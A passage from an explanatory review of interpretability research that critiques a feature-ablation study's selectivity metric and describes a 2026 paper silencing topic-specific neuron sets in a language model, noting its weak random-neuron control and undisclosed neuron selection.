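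Selectivity doesn't measure how much knowledge the model lost. Loss increases of 0.02 and 0.01 give a selectivity of 2, and so do increases of 2 and 1. Also, 500 features make up 12 percent of the smallest dictionary but less than 1 percent of the largest, so part of the improvement could come from a weaker intervention. The study can't show whether the pattern holds for biology, where knowledge comes from many sources and overlaps with other subjects.

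The experiment still helps show whether models use their features, because it never pushed activations below zero. It reduced the most specific feature to about 2 percent of its normal activation and the other features by less. This raised the loss on the target author more than on the other authors, whereas setting one biology feature to zero had no noticeable effect. A model may depend on a group of features even if it can do without any one of them.

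### Silencing a topic's neurons

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026), also from November, used much larger groups of individual neurons. Its hypothesis was that Qwen3.8-27B stores abstract patterns, such as the tipping point, separately from the topics they apply to. Each pattern or topic had a set of 40,000 to 53,000 of the model's roughly 1.1 million neurons, or about 4 percent. Nordfors zeroed all the neurons in a set at every token and asked the model to name the pattern and the subject of a text.

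One text described the sudden collapse of an ecosystem. Before the intervention, the model identified the pattern as a critical transition and the subject as ecosystem resilience. With the ecology neurons silenced, it still described a critical phenomenon but gave the subject as biophysics, and it interpreted "species" as a stand-in for "particles". The other text was about a deadlocked legislature. Silencing the politics neurons made the model say the subject was the physics of amorphous solids. Silencing the same number of random neurons changed neither answer.

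These results fit the idea that a model's knowledge of a text's topic depends on a large set of neurons, each of which also has other functions. That would help explain why removing the French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in their largest model did so little harm. But the evidence is weak. Nordfors wrote the test texts, chose which cases to show, and doesn't disclose how the neurons were selected. The paper shows the loss of a topic on only two texts, and the one about the legislature compares its members to a pile of grains, so physics was already an obvious alternative.

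Random neurons are also a weak control, because many of them may be nearly inactive on the text. A fairer comparison would silence neurons for an unrelated topic, chosen to be equally active on the same passage. If only silencing the ecology neurons impaired the model's answer about ecology, it would be much clearer that the answer depended on those neurons in particular.
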